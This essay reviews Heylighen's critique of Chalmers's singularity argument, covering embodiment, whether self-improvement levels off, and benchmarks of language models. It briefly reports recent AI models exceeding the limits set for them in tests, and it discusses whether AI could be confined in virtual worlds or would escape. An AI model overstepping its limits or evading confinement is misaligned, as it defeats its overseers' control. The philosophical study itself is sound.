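# Francis Heylighen's "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out": the case for a global brain instead of an isolated superintelligence

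## The paper and the argument it answers

*A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) is a paper by Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, on whether machines could become far more intelligent than people. Heylighen argues that intelligence is rooted in constant sensing and acting in the world, so an AI cut off from the world could not acquire it. He thinks superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a self-organizing network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the global brain. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* as one of several commentaries on *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers.

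Heylighen uses the brain in a vat as an image for a thinking system kept running without a body or any interaction with the outside world. "Break out" in the title alludes to a passage in which Chalmers asks whether people could keep an advanced AI confined.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers restated an older argument so that critics could test it step by step. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

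Chalmers begins with three grades of machine. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters (the equivalence premise).
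2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, unless there are defeaters. To be cautious, Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought the hard part was finding the right algorithms. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

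A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be one, and so would a decision to ban the research. The term doesn't cover everything that could prevent superintelligence, because that would make the conclusion trivially true. Heylighen holds that an isolated AI would lack the capacity itself, so he is disputing a premise, and his objection can't be dismissed by citing the qualifier "absent defeaters".

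Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to be able to produce it faster. The extension premise requires the method that first produces AI to be "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because improving the process does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. But programs and learning algorithms can nearly always be improved.

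The amplification premise restates Good's recursion as a mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, and let δ be the margin between them. If every AIₙ creates an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, enough steps will reach AI++. The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He identifies this thesis as the most promising point at which to challenge the argument.

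Throughout, Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is a matter of how a system behaves, regardless of what goes on inside it. For readers who doubt that "intelligence" is one measurable thing, he substitutes any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, as long as other capacities people care about increase with it. Neither version mentions a body or an environment. A defender can say that this makes the premises general enough to cover every kind of AI, but Heylighen considers the omission the argument's mistake.

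### Senses of "singularity"

Heylighen and Chalmers also use the word "singularity" differently. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The strict sense comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers they improve. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last: two years, then one, then six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physics rules that out, but Chalmers's argument does not depend on it. His own "core" sense is Good's recursion, with or without a runaway increase in speed.

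Heylighen prefers to use "singularity" for a discontinuity beyond which extrapolation from the past fails. This is close to the usage of Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who introduced the term. His *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) described "a point where our models must be discarded". Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Chalmers cites, sorted writers on the singularity into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon past which nobody can predict, and the intelligence explosion. Chalmers belongs to the third. Heylighen draws on the first two, since he gets his date for the singularity from accelerating trends but declines to extend them past it.

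The date depends on the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. A quantity that grows exponentially is finite on every date, but one that grows hyperbolically, such as C/(T − t), where t is the time and C a constant, becomes infinite on a particular date T. No real quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic curve fitted to real data must stop fitting by T. In an entry for an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, Heylighen (1997) wrote that several trends appeared to be heading for such a point in the first half of the twenty-first century. He expected a transition to a new mode of development, whose laws nobody could yet guess, rather than an actual infinity. Ten years later, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, he put the date at around 2040 and interpreted it as the transition to the global brain.

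The curve gives a reason to think that the trend must break, but a slowdown in innovation would break it just as surely. The claim that the break will be the arrival of a global brain therefore needs other support.

### The leakproof singularity

Chalmers argues that superintelligence is likely, then considers how people might survive its arrival. An AI with a body in the physical world could compete with humans for resources or harm them directly. He therefore suggests creating the first AI and AI+ systems in virtual worlds, simulated environments inside a computer, where people can study them before deciding whether to allow them any contact with the real world. He calls the ideal case, in which nothing gets out of the simulation, the leakproof singularity.

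Chalmers concludes almost at once that complete isolation is unattainable. A system that lets nothing out is useless, and observing it lets out information that affects the observer. Complete isolation would also require keeping out all information about humans, but the humans who design the simulated world leave traces of themselves in it. Chalmers thinks confinement would almost certainly fail against a superintelligence that did not want to be confined, but he still recommends it for the early stages because he considers it safer than starting with robots.

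Heylighen treats this safety proposal as Chalmers's account of how superintelligence would come about, in which a program in a sealed simulation improves itself until it is superhuman and the problem is then how to keep it in. There is some support for this reading in the text. Chalmers does write that many cycles of improvement might in principle run inside a virtual world and lead to AI++ there, and he says without much qualification that people should design AI in virtual worlds. But none of his three premises is about confinement. He also expects that an explosion inside a simulation "may be limited", because the computer running the simulation caps the speed and capacity of any system inside it. He rather welcomes this limit because it would give people time to examine the early systems. If those turned out well, the next steps would be limited communication and then a connection to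 bodies in the physical world. Heylighen and Chalmers therefore partly agree that a sealed AI would not get very far, though Chalmers attributes this to a shortage of computing power and Heylighen to the lack of a real world to interact with.

The misreading weakens some of Heylighen's objections more than others. His claim that self-improvement in a closed system would level off depends on it entirely, because a closed system receives no data while it runs, and an AI with cameras or an internet connection is not closed.

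The objection from embodiment depends in part on the AI being confined. As Uziel Awret (2012) summarizes it in the *Introduction* to the commentaries, Heylighen holds that confinement to a virtual environment would greatly diminish an AI's capacity, and that no simulation could reproduce senses that evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years. This counts directly against the leakproof proposal. It also applies to the emulation argument, which doesn't involve confinement, because emulating only a brain leaves out the body. The objection is much weaker against an AI that its makers equip with a body and release into the ordinary world.

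The claim that superhuman intelligence can emerge *only* in a distributed network does not depend on the leakproof passage. It would count against a single AI, however well connected. The case against sealed systems does not support this claim, because an AI that fails in isolation may only need a connection to the outside world.

### The charge of Cartesian materialism

Heylighen opens his paper by complaining more generally that Chalmers's approach is reductionist and amounts to "Cartesian materialism". The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined that phrase for the view that rejects Descartes's immaterial soul but still pictures a place in the brain where everything comes together and becomes conscious. Other writers use it more broadly, for the view that only what happens inside the skull is essential to the mind. The broader sense suits Heylighen's purpose better, because he opposes the idea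 that one could understand intelligence by studying the brain, or a program that replaces it, apart from its surroundings.

The label fits Chalmers badly. He holds that facts about experience are something over and above the physical facts, so he is not a materialist about consciousness. In 1998 he and Andy Clark also proposed the "extended mind", the thesis that a person's mind is not confined to the skull and can include tools and surroundings. His 2010 article lists a brain embedded in an ever more sophisticated environment among the possible paths to greater-than-human intelligence.

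Chalmers denies that the argument rests on his views about consciousness. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to his commentators, he says that those views play "only a marginal role". He is responding to Dennett, who had read the article as being fundamentally about consciousness, but the remark also answers the part of Heylighen's charge that concerns consciousness. His reply to Heylighen himself is about intelligence. He says that the argument does not depend on equating intelligence with information-processing, and that if a body is crucial to intelligence, AI can have one.

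The remaining complaint is narrower and concerns the emulation argument. Awret thinks that Heylighen rejects two of its steps, that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it. The first attribution seems doubtful. Chalmers defines a machine only as a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, and someone can accept that the brain fits this definition while believing that it works in partnership with a body. The second attribution is more plausible. Chalmers defines emulating a brain as simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. If that behaviour depends from moment to moment on what the body and the surroundings are doing, a simulated brain on its own will not reproduce it. Chalmers can answer by simulating the surroundings too, which he grants would take more resources. The disagreement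 would then be about how much of the world an emulation has to include, and no longer about Descartes.

### The symposium

Awret recounts that he and Chalmers were talking at a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson when they agreed that Chalmers's lecture on the singularity would suit a special issue of the journal. The 26 invited and submitted commentaries eventually filled two issues. The contributors included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, a physicist, an economist and a neuroscientist. Heylighen was the only contributor Chalmers listed under cybernetics.

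Chalmers sorted the commentators by their attitude to a singularity. About four wholeheartedly endorsed it as likely, and about eleven leaned that way or discussed the possibility sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical, and about seven, including Heylighen, were wholeheartedly sceptical. Chalmers added that only three of those seven had engaged with his arguments in detail, and that Heylighen had not really done so.

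Heylighen predicts a singularity around 2040, at the end of the three decades within which Chalmers would have been surprised to see AI merely equal to humans. Chalmers's classification of him is still correct, because it concerns the singularity in Chalmers's core sense, a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Heylighen denies that a stand-alone AI could set off such a rise. He instead predicts a break in the development of society as a whole.

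The two positions are closer than the count suggests. Chalmers had stipulated in 2010 that technologically extended minds count as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent one would be an AI+. In his reply he wrote of "systems" instead of "machines" to allow for an intelligence explosion in humans through enhancement. A network of people and computers that became more intelligent than any human and kept improving itself could arguably meet both conditions. Awret noticed that the extended-mind route resembles Heylighen's scenario. The idea already existed in 1993, when Vinge listed large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users as one of four ways superhuman intelligence might arise.

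Chalmers doubted that such a route would go far enough. He expected any system with a biological core to run into limits of speed and brain architecture, so enhancement would be a first stage at best. Another commentator, the economist Robin Hanson, proposed that cultural and economic growth would produce superintelligence without any special help from AI. Chalmers replied that there was little reason to expect a community's intelligence to rise within centuries by anything like the difference between a mouse and a human.

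## Why an AI without a body or a world could not be intelligent

Heylighen's objection from embodiment concerns what an AI would need in order to be intelligent at all. It draws on the view of intelligence as rooted in sensing and acting, known as situated and embodied cognition, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is continuing adaptation. An agent acts, senses what its action has changed and corrects itself, and this feedback carries a great deal of information at every moment.
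2. Such feedback requires sensors and effectors (devices for acting, such as hands) comparable to those of a living body, and engineers will not match those in the foreseeable future.
3. An AI in a virtual world has no sensors or effectors that reach the real world.
4. Such an AI can therefore be at best a sophisticated expert system, a program that answers specialist questions from knowledge that people have put into it.

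The first premise comes from cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. Someone carrying a full cup of coffee across a room watches it tilt and steadies her hand, making many small corrections for what she failed to predict. A system that could only plan would need a nearly perfect model of the floor, the cup and the liquid, and its errors would pile up because nothing would correct them. The amount of feedback also matters, because with too little, most errors go unnoticed. Each human eye, for example, sends feedback to the brain through about a million nerve fibres.

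Premises 1 and 3 are enough for the argument against a sealed AI. Heylighen needs premise 2 to extend the argument to robots, because otherwise an engineer could answer him by building the AI a body. But premise 2 is an engineering forecast made in 2012, and the argument depends on it for anything beyond sealed simulations.

### Cyc, Watson and the insect

Heylighen supports the argument with three cases from the history of AI. The oldest is Cyc, a project the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give a computer common sense. His staff typed in everyday knowledge as logical statements, hoping the program would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. More than 25 years later, it still did not know enough. AI researchers call this difficulty the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, because people know far more than they can put into words, and writing down even the part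 they can state takes too long. Heylighen concludes that an intelligent system has to acquire its knowledge through its own dealings with the world. Cyc supports only the weaker conclusion that typing the knowledge in does not work, and leaves open whether a program could learn from the enormous amount of text people had already written for each other.

IBM's Watson, the computer that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, came closer to doing that. Heylighen was unimpressed because Watson's knowledge came from the millions of people who had written its source texts, so the achievement was partly theirs. He also objected that Watson had no purposes of its own and did nothing until somebody asked it a question.

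Finally, Heylighen put the robots of his day at the level of a primitive insect. An insect can find food and escape predators in cluttered surroundings with a tiny nervous system, but robots with far more computing power could not do as well. If decades of work had produced only such robots, a body with anything like human senses was a long way off. This comparison is the direct evidence for premise 2, though evidence of this kind goes out of date fastest.

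### The argument from values

Feedback is useful only to an agent that can tell better from worse. Heylighen argues that people get this ability from evolution, culture and experience. Evolution made pain unpleasant and food attractive, people learn from their culture what to admire and avoid, and each person's successes and failures refine these preferences. An AI that had always lived in a sealed simulation would have none of these sources, so it could not tell what matters.

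He connects this with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 as a difficulty in logic. A program that reasons about an action must also work out the endless list of things that the action leaves unchanged. Philosophers later widened this into the problem of how to tell what is relevant. Dennett's example is a robot that must fetch its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. When the bomb explodes, the robot is still proving that pulling the battery out on its wagon will not change the colour of the walls. An animal in danger never considers the colour of the walls, because it cares about getting away.

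The frame problem shows that a system needs some way of ranking what deserves attention, but that ranking may not have to come from the system's own evolution, culture and experience. A chess program ranks positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, a goal its programmers supplied. Heylighen could answer that a goal written for one game gives no guidance outside it, and most AI systems in 2012 did have goals that narrow.

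### Chalmers's replies

Chalmers answered these objections briefly, claiming that the argument does not depend on equating intelligence with information-processing. A critic who thinks that intelligence is really understanding can substitute "understanding" for "intelligence", and there will still be reason to expect machines that understand as well as people and then better. The same substitution works with Heylighen's definition. If intelligence is adaptive interaction with an environment, there is reason to expect machines that adapt better than people do. Heylighen's first premise can still hold, but it becomes a requirement for the machine instead of a reason to think it impossible. The requirement is demanding, since an emulated brain with nothing to interact with would no longer count as AI.

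Chalmers's reply that AI can have a body also applies to culture, because engineers could place a robot among other intelligent systems or simulate the whole setting. Heylighen's remaining argument against the robot version is premise 2, but he was writing about the foreseeable future and Chalmers about centuries. In his reply, Chalmers guessed that people would be able to simulate brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for whatever structure remained and a third "for embodiment and environmental interactions", and admitted that these were rough estimates. So Heylighen could be right about sensors and effectors for decades to come without refuting Chalmers's claims.

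The objection is harder to answer if the AI lives in a simulated world. Programmers can simulate only what they know about, so the AI could not discover facts about the real world that they had left out. Chalmers could fairly reply that intelligence does not require knowledge of the real world. But an AI that knew only a simplified world would be little use for the science and engineering that a singularity is supposed to accelerate.

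Chalmers called it an "intriguing point" that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion until it levelled off. He then observed that Heylighen expected an AI to lack values only because values require a rich environment, so the worry does not apply to an AI that has one. This seems right as a reply to what Heylighen wrote, but it overlooks the fact that an environment shows an agent what happened after it acted, not whether that was good. Natural selection solved this problem in animals by eliminating those that wanted the wrong things. The designers of an AI in a rich environment would still have to supply a substitute, such as a reward or a body of human opinion to learn from.

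### Three kinds of isolation

Heylighen's brain in a vat has no body, no current interaction with the world, and no information that came from the world. A system can be isolated in some of these ways but not others, and actual systems usually are.

| System | Body | Interaction with the world while running | Information that came from the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developed in a perfectly sealed simulation | None | None | None |
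| Watson during the quiz | None, apart from a device to press the buzzer | The quiz questions and the other players' moves | Text written by people |
| Language model with the internet disabled | None | The task it receives | Text, and often images, made by people |
| Language model with web search and other tools | None | Extensive, through software | The same, plus whatever it looks up |
| Robot controlled by a trained model | Yes | Continuous, through sensors and effectors | Training data and its own experience |

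Only the sealed simulation matches the brain in a vat, and nobody has built an advanced AI that way, so whether such a system could think is a philosophical question. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses, not even bodily ones. He argues that it could do arithmetic, know that it exists, and entertain hypotheses about the structure of an outside world, but that it could not fully grasp what red is or have the ordinary concept of water, which depends on some connection to water. He finds the claim that all thinking involves the body much less plausible than the claim that some thinking does.

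Chalmers asks whether a pure thinker is conceivable and whether anything known about thought rules it out. This can show at most that premise 1 is not a necessary truth, not that anyone could produce such a thinker. Chalmers himself says that a human born without any working senses would very probably never develop the ability to think. Heylighen's claim about how intelligence develops could still be right.

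Heylighen calls the idea of an AI manipulating its makers a "paranoid fantasy". That looks too confident now that recent models have exceeded the limits set for them in tests. But those models had learned from human writing and could act through software, so they were not isolated in his sense.

### Language models as a test

A language model learns by predicting text, most of which people wrote. It has no body, and its makers can cut it off from the internet, so it can be used to test what happens when an AI has only one of the three connections, information from the world.

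Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) came close to running that test in *TheoPhysEval*. They gave five AI agents (language models with software that lets them use tools) 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, without hints. Most of the problems would take a world expert about a day or less. Each agent attempted every problem once with web search and once without internet access, when it could still write and run programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with the web and 46 without it, but with only one attempt per condition, a difference of three could be chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way.

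Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. According to the physicists, a human could not even understand the notation in one problem without looking up the paper behind it. They infer that the models have memorized large parts of the literature. These scores therefore depended little on current interaction with the world and heavily on information that people had already gathered from it.

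A defender of Heylighen might say that a sophisticated expert system does just this. The problems do require applying known techniques to new cases, and Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" research. Some of the experts had also used AI to work out their solutions, so the solutions may have leaked. But Chandra and colleagues also note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The label "expert system" does not fit that work, because nobody had put the answers in. Success in mathematics is the least surprising kind for a system without a body, though, since mathematics is the field that would best suit Chalmers's pure thinker.

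Paid work is more varied. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent reached 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. It still fell short on most projects, and some of those failures may come from a lack of experience of the physical world. But the score rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months without anyone giving the models bodies. The index covers only work that people do at a computer, so it doesn't measure how much a body would help with other work.

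These results count against Heylighen's conclusion as a prediction about what an AI without a body could do, but they fit his remark about Watson much better. Vasilaki (2025), whose background is in computational neuroscience, gives a very similar description of language models in *In Dialogue with Intelligence*. Vasilaki calls them "Collective Knowledge" because they reflect what people have written, and thinks their intelligence appears only when a user's prompts evoke it. The user supplies the continuity, because the model keeps no memory between sessions and learns from a conversation only if its makers retrain it on the record.

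Vasilaki's essay reflects on one researcher's long conversations with ChatGPT-4, and part of it is out of date. The agents in the physics test worked for up to eight hours on most problems without a user to keep them on course, though someone still had to set the problem. The point about where the knowledge comes from has held up better, although it proves less than Heylighen wanted. A physicist also gets most of her knowledge from other people's writing, and nobody concludes that her intelligence is really theirs. She differs from the AI in that she could go and check what she has read.

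Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, thinks this difference is decisive. Harnad, a cognitive scientist, named the symbol-grounding problem in 1990, the problem of how words can mean anything to a system that can define them only by other words. Someone who knew no Chinese could not learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. In his studies of dictionaries, about 1,000 words were enough to define all the rest. A person who has learned those words by seeing and handling things can learn the others from definitions. A language model has no such starting set, so its words are "parasitic" on the experience of the people who wrote its training text.

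Chalmers describes the same dependence but draws the opposite conclusion. People's use of the name "Obama" traces back causally to Obama, so a system that learns the name from them is already connected to him, as a newspaper reader is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers remain deeply divided over whether models understand language. Heylighen's argument gains little whichever side is right. Harnad grants that the models perform astonishingly well and denies only that they understand, whereas Chalmers's singularity argument is about what systems can do.

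Anyone defending premise 1 faces the same choice. After training, a language model adapts only within the task at hand, so if intelligence *is* continuing adaptation, the model lacks it however many problems it solves. The premise is then true by definition, but it no longer implies that the model will be bad at anything. If the premise instead means that an AI needs rich feedback from the world to perform well, it is a prediction about performance, and the results in physics and mathematics contradict it for a large class of intellectual work.

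### Seeing, acting and choosing

Heylighen's view should do better on tasks that depend on the senses, and some evidence suggests that it does. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, over repeated runs and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with it than with text. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer.

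The lack of a body may not explain these results. Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it concentrates on known weak spots. The 73% also depends on how many of the questions involved pictures. Models that miscount mugs may just need better training on images. An embodied agent could also lean over and look again, but neither benchmark tests whether the models failed because they couldn't do that.

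Giving models images has so far made less difference to their other abilities than the embodied view would suggest. Chalmers notes that the text-only and image-reading versions of GPT-4 did about equally well on standardized exams. He also cites studies by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, in which a model trained only on text about colours arranged them in nearly the same way as one that had also seen images. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats the understanding that comes from adding images or other inputs as shallow, but it starts from that assumption and defines deep understanding as human-like. The more serious reservation is that none of these comparisons involves acting. Heylighen's premise concerns a loop in which the agent's own movements change what it senses, and a model looking at stored pictures has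 no such loop.

Robots do have that loop. Driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in American cities for several years, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that robots are at the level of a primitive insect, though a car has only a few ways to act and an insect's body does much more. Chalmers also reports a finding relevant to premise 2, that researchers can adapt what a language model has learned from text to control action, with only brief further training. Heylighen expected intelligence to develop through a body's interaction with the world, but such a machine gets much of its knowledge from people with bodies before it has a body of its own. Engineers therefore have less need to match human senses, because the robot does not have to learn everything through its own.

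The argument from values has also kept some force. An agent that solves a physics problem has picked out the few relevant formulas from an immense literature, so the frame problem does not paralyse it as it did Dennett's robot. But Chandra and colleagues write that current agents lack physicists' "taste" in choosing problems. When asked for new ones, the agents dwell on details that a human might find uninteresting. They are also not good at dropping a problem that proves too hard and finding an easier one that is just as interesting. The physicists say they cannot quantify these impressions and make no claim about future systems. Still, Heylighen thought that a system without values would lack the ability to know which questions are worth asking.

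## Why self-improvement in a closed system would level off

In his second argument, Heylighen grants the sealed AI some intelligence and considers how far it could improve itself. He claims that processes that build on their own results speed up at first, but end in an attractor unless matter, energy and information keep flowing in. An attractor is a region of possible states that a system can enter but not leave. The simplest is a fixed point, a single state in which the system stays. An AI that improves itself in a closed system is such a process, so Heylighen concludes that its gains will shrink until it stops improving.

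### Square roots, supercompilers and artificial life

Heylighen gives the example of repeatedly taking the square root of a number. Starting from 100, this gives 10, 3.16, 1.78 and 1.33, and the results keep falling towards 1, which is its own square root. The results approach 1 from any positive starting number.

His next example is closer to AI. A supercompiler, invented by the computer scientist Valentin Turchin, is a program that rewrites other programs so that they do the same job faster. Since it is also a program, it could be run on itself. Heylighen supposes that the first rewrite doubles its speed, the second multiplies it by 1.3, and the third by 1.1. After three rounds it runs about 2.9 times as fast as the original, and there is little left to gain.

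These figures appear to be illustrative. They can't be measurements from Turchin's 1986 paper on supercompilers, because nobody had a supercompiler that could process itself until Turchin and two colleagues described one in 1996. The pattern is still plausible, since a program contains a limited amount of waste. But a supercompiler has to preserve what a program does, so one that has processed itself finds the same shortcuts as the original, only sooner. Chalmers stipulated that an increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence, and his argument is about designers that become better at designing.

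Heylighen also cites artificial-life simulations, in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for space in a computer's memory. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, parasites soon appeared that used other programs' copying instructions, followed by hosts that resisted them. In simulations like this, complexity rises for a while and then stagnates. This is Heylighen's best evidence because people observed it, but it doesn't show that isolation caused the stagnation. The simulated worlds were also very simple and rewarded little besides efficient copying, so greater complexity may have brought no advantage.

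He draws the theory behind the examples from W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, and the chemist Ilya Prigogine. Ashby argued that a system left to itself under fixed laws settles into an equilibrium. Prigogine studied how open systems can build up order as long as energy flows through them. For example, a thin layer of oil heated from below forms a regular pattern of cells in which the oil rises and sinks. The pattern disappears when the heating stops.

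Ashby's point has a short proof for computers. A computer with a fixed memory has a finite number of states, and if nothing comes in from outside, each state determines the next. The computer must eventually return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats itself forever. So a sealed AI must end in an attractor. But this can take a very long time, since a memory of just 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The proof also doesn't show how intelligent the AI will be by the time it starts repeating itself. Prigogine's work is less relevant, because a sealed AI that is plugged into the mains still gets all the energy it needs, but no new information.

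### Three series of gains

Heylighen's example converges because he chose the square root function. If he had multiplied by 1.1 each time instead, the numbers would have grown without limit, even though each result would still have depended only on the one before. Whether self-improvement levels off depends on how the size of the gain changes from one generation to the next. In every case in the table, the AI starts at level 1 and its first gain is 10%.

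| Gains | Level after 10 generations | Level after 100 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | About 13,800 | No ceiling |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time | 1.21 | 1.21 | Ceiling near 1.21 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on (10%/*n* in generation *n*) | 1.33 | 1.67 | No ceiling |

With a constant gain of 10% per generation, the AI passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations, whereas with halving gains it has nearly stopped improving after five. Gains of 10%/*n* also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so shrinking gains do not imply a ceiling. This does little to support the idea of a singularity, however, because the AI needs about 620 generations to double its level and about six billion to multiply it by ten.

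The ceiling can also be very high. If each gain is 99% of the one before, instead of half, the AI levels off at roughly 17,000 times where it started. Heylighen concedes that the early gains might be enough to produce AI+ or even AI++, and Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics set an upper limit. Both therefore expect an intelligence explosion to level off, but the argument from attractors cannot show whether that would happen below human level or far above it.

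### Diminishing returns

In the same symposium, the AI researcher Drew McDermott similarly objected that a series of improvements, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his own argument rules out such a series because it requires every generation to improve on its predecessor by at least the fixed margin δ. The reply is correct, but it leaves open whether the improvements would stay that large.

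Chalmers thinks so because of the proportionality thesis. If AI₀ can design AI₁, which is δ more intelligent, then AI₁ can design something δ more intelligent than anything AI₀ could design, so the step stays the same size. The thesis fails if returns diminish. Chalmers himself uses the halving series to illustrate how that might happen, and Heylighen's supercompiler follows the same pattern. Heylighen was therefore in effect attacking the thesis, although Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. Chalmers's short reply to Heylighen dealt only with the lack of values as a possible cause of levelling off, so his response to the rest of the argument has to be inferred from his replies to McDermott.

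One of those replies is that intelligent designers do not have to keep refining one method. A hill-climber who takes only upward steps gets stuck on the nearest summit, like an engineer who keeps perfecting the propeller when a better engineer would think of the jet engine. Chalmers calls finding such new methods "hill-leaping" and expects more intelligent systems to keep doing it. He also thinks small differences in design ability tend to produce much larger differences in the systems designed. The supercompiler applies a fixed set of techniques, so it is a poor model for a designer that can find new ones. But Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument, and that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on these issues.

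Heylighen also reports a parody of the intelligence explosion argument, suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, could teach others to teach even better, leading to a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone would believe this, because a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, and the capacity of the human brain sets a limit. Unlike a human, an AI can replace its own "brain", but in a closed system it can change only its software, not its hardware.

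Fixed hardware also weakens Chalmers's fallback argument that even if better algorithms ran out, greater speed and numbers could continue the improvement. A being that achieved in a second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would, he argues, be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. But that would require enormous computing power, which a sealed system would need to have from the start.

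The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued against proportionality. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent.

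As long as hardware keeps doubling, a linear gain still provides the fixed step that Chalmers needs. Whether a gain is linear also depends on how it is measured. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. But if each step needs twice as much computing as the last, an AI on a fixed set of machines will soon run short of computing power. This supports Heylighen's claim about closed systems more than it supports a general case against the singularity.

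### Systems that train themselves

Heylighen's claim that information has to keep flowing in seems obvious in one sense, because a sealed computation cannot produce anything that its starting state did not already determine. But a mathematician in a locked room learns a great deal by proving theorems that were already implicit in her axioms. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) mentions a measure designed for this situation, epiplexity, which is the information that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. By a measure like that, a system can learn from material it has generated itself.

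Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, gives conditions under which this could go on indefinitely. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, imagines a learning agent inside a closed system and an observer outside who judges its performance but cannot tell it anything. The agent needs three things:

- feedback, generated inside the system, that stays in line with what the observer cares about;
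- coverage, meaning that it keeps producing varied enough experience to learn from;
- enough memory and computing power.

Schaul argues that if feedback and coverage remain good enough, only resources limit how far the agent can improve. His example is a system that writes mathematical proofs, has a program check them, and collects lemmas to use in harder proofs. He admits that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem, because a proof is either valid or not. In 2024 he thought that no existing way of training language models provided good enough feedback for learning in a closed system. Human judgements would be suitable, but they come from outside the system. A model trained to imitate them could be part of the system, but the agent might learn to exploit the model's mistakes, and nothing in the system would correct them.

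Board games meet the conditions easily. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) traces self-training back to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and random moves, and within hours it was playing chess better than the best existing program, which was already far stronger than any person. It could tell from the rules who had won, and because it was its own opponent, the opposition improved as fast as it did. Its progress slowed, as Heylighen would expect, but only once it was far above human level. To defend his argument, Heylighen has to say that the rules of chess describe everything that can happen in the game, and that no set of rules does this for the real world.

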